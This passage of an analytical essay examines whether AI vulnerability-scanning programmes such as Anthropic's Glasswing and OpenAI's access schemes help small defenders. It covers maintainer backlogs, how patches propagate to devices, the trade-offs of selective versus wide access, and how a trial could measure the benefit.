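The model can search thousands of projects at once, but several people then have to handle each finding. For flaws that are checked before being reported, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a new version. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

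Many of these projects have very few developers. In a study that OpenAI cites, the Linux Foundation and Harvard found that fewer than ten developers had written over 90 per cent of the year's new code in 94 per cent of the widely used projects they examined. Suppose such a team receives ten reports of real flaws a week and can repair two. After six months it has repaired 52, and 208 are waiting. If a model found flaws twice as fast, the team would still have repaired only 52, and 468 would be waiting.

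False reports slow the team down further. If Stenberg spent three hours on each of the 19 reports he rejected, he lost 57 hours that he could have spent on repairs. Anthropic pays for checking that spares maintainers much of this work, but by October only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings had been checked. Its free scanning service lets projects ask for the results and sort through them on their own. A large project with spare staff may find this useful, but for volunteers it mostly moves the backlog from Anthropic to them.

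Companies that scan their own code can fix flaws without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. Within three weeks of releasing a scanning product that used a public model, Anthropic reported that its customers had patched over 2,100 flaws, 28 times the number of serious open-source repairs it had counted by then. OpenAI reported that by June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 others to be fixed. Neither total separates dangerous flaws from trivial ones, and the software's judgements are less reliable than a person's.

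OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme is meant to add people at the slow stage. It pays security specialists to confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and prepare repairs before maintainers see anything. More than 30 projects, including cURL, had joined by June, and an initial five-day effort led to dozens of accepted patches. Someone has to find and pay specialists for every project, so the scheme may be hard to extend to thousands of projects. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security consists of credits, which, as The Next Web observes, help only projects that already have people to use them.

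### How a repair reaches people without the tool

When a software maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits, whether or not they have heard of Glasswing. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older model. Firefox users didn't need access to an AI model to get these fixes, and most only had to let the browser update.

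Suppose a program has ten million users and its maker repairs a flaw with the model's help. If 80 per cent of users install the update, giving one organisation access has protected eight million people. If the model's developer had instead given access to 1,000 of the users, they might have found the same flaw, but if the code is closed they could only have reported it or stopped using the program. This is the strongest reason for starting with a few large suppliers, and why Anthropic could claim that 50 partners reduced the risk for billions of people.

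The benefit shrinks when several parties have to act before a repair reaches a device. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have repaired it, but the maker of each device has to include the new version in an update, and the owner has to install that update. If makers do so for 70 per cent of devices and owners update 60 per cent of those, the repair reaches 42 per cent. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers have fixed it. Attackers can use the published repair to learn where to look on the remaining devices.

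A hospital also faces dangers that no supplier can remove. It may have written some of its own software, left a default password on a scanner, or given a former employee access to its records. These are often the flaws that matter most to trailing-edge organisations. Such organisations need someone to examine their own systems, so programmes that reach them through subsidies, training or a security company's products are more relevant to them than Glasswing's original design. In September OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 such products and services, though mainly for businesses that already buy security.

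Records of newly disclosed flaws suggest that large suppliers are repairing more. Epoch AI found a sharp rise in the flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. But a count of disclosed flaws can't show whether the software has become safer, because it doesn't include how many flaws remain or how many users have updated.

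It is equally hard to judge the danger from how many flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck attributed 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026 up to early November, and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. Garrity sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful repair would also keep the number low. Attack statistics leave out flaws that software makers fixed before any attacker learned of them, as well as flaws that were never worth exploiting.

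### Who should get access, and who decides

Anthropic argues for selective access because it would give the most important defenders a head start. It expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and feared that some would release them without safeguards. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On this view, everyone who uses common software benefits from each month that a few suppliers can repair it before attackers have the same tool.

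Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, favours making such models widely available and monitoring how people use them. This would help small defenders before attackers find another model. It would also let a company that runs a model on its own computers see suspicious requests and close the accounts behind them, which it cannot do once an attacker switches to an open-weight model.

Whether a company should admit everyone and monitor them or admit only vetted defenders depends largely on how well the monitoring works and how much damage the remaining attackers can do. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model, of whom 100 are attackers. If the company admits everyone, and its monitoring stops 90 per cent of attackers in time but wrongly suspends 1 per cent of defenders, ten attackers and about 98,900 defenders keep their access. If it admits only 200 vetted defenders, no attackers get in,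 but 99,700 defenders go without. Wide access looks better if each attacker could at most rob a few shops, but much worse if one could shut down a country's hospitals.

Identity checks are a compromise, but they show who a person is rather than what they intend. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group misused an Anthropic tool by claiming to be testing defences. Attackers can also steal approved accounts. If each account has a 0.1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that attackers get at least one is about 5 per cent with 50 accounts and over 99 per cent with 5,000. OpenAI's hardware key requirement is meant to lower the risk for each account, and it matters more as the programme grows.

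Critics of selective access also object that a private company decides whom to protect. Anthropic's launch partners included a large bank and two companies that sell security products, which all compete with firms that were not invited. The Next Web writes that Europe's access to Mythos "took a standoff to arrange". Even if the list is well chosen, the people left off it have no vote and no obvious way to appeal.

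OpenAI's answer is to use objective criteria that anyone can try to meet, and to automate the decisions over time. That removes some of the arbitrariness, though the company still writes the criteria. A volunteer who maintains an important software library under a pseudonym may refuse to hand over a passport. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who do not let it keep a record of their requests, and a hospital may not want such records kept because of its patients' data. A government could set the criteria instead, but the June export order showed that a government may also shut out defenders.

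The results from 2026 support a mixture of wide and restricted access. Open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, so giving more outsiders a tool for finding flaws would have done little good and might have overwhelmed maintainers with reports. Organisations that own their code and have staff to change it repaired flaws quickly even with publicly available models, so wider access probably did prevent harm for them. Small organisations that neither write software nor employ security staff gain little from direct access under either policy until someone helps them use it.

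In October Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that risk had not yet fallen enough. It did not say how it measured risk.

### What would show that small defenders gained

Nearly all the published figures are counts of flaws, repairs or accounts, or sums of money. To find out whether a small water company or a dental practice is safer, researchers would need to know how often such organisations suffer a successful attack and how much each attack costs them, broken down by organisation size. The two companies could already publish how many of their approved users have fewer than, say, 50 employees, how much of the subsidy those users have spent, and how many serious flaws they have repaired as a result.

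Comparing organisations that joined with those that did not would be misleading, because the ones that apply are probably better run. If more organisations ask for subsidised help than OpenAI can serve at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and have the rest wait six months. The difference in successful attacks between the groups would then be a fair estimate of the effect. Economists similarly used the staggered arrival of the LoJack car tracker in American cities to measure its effect on car theft.

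Such a trial would have to be large. If 5 per cent of small organisations suffer a serious attack during the trial, and help cuts this to 4 per cent, researchers would need roughly 6,700 organisations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If help halved the rate to 2.5 per cent, about 900 in each group would be enough. Smaller trials could measure something more common, such as the share of serious flaws still open after 30 days.

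Researchers should also follow organisations outside the trial. If attackers turn to these when the helped organisations become harder to break into, the trial will make the benefit to society look larger than it is. If suppliers' repairs are protecting everyone, attacks may decline in both groups, and comparing the groups will not show that benefit. To detect it, researchers could compare small organisations that run software from Glasswing partners with similar ones that run other software, before and after April 2026, and record how long each took to install the repairs.
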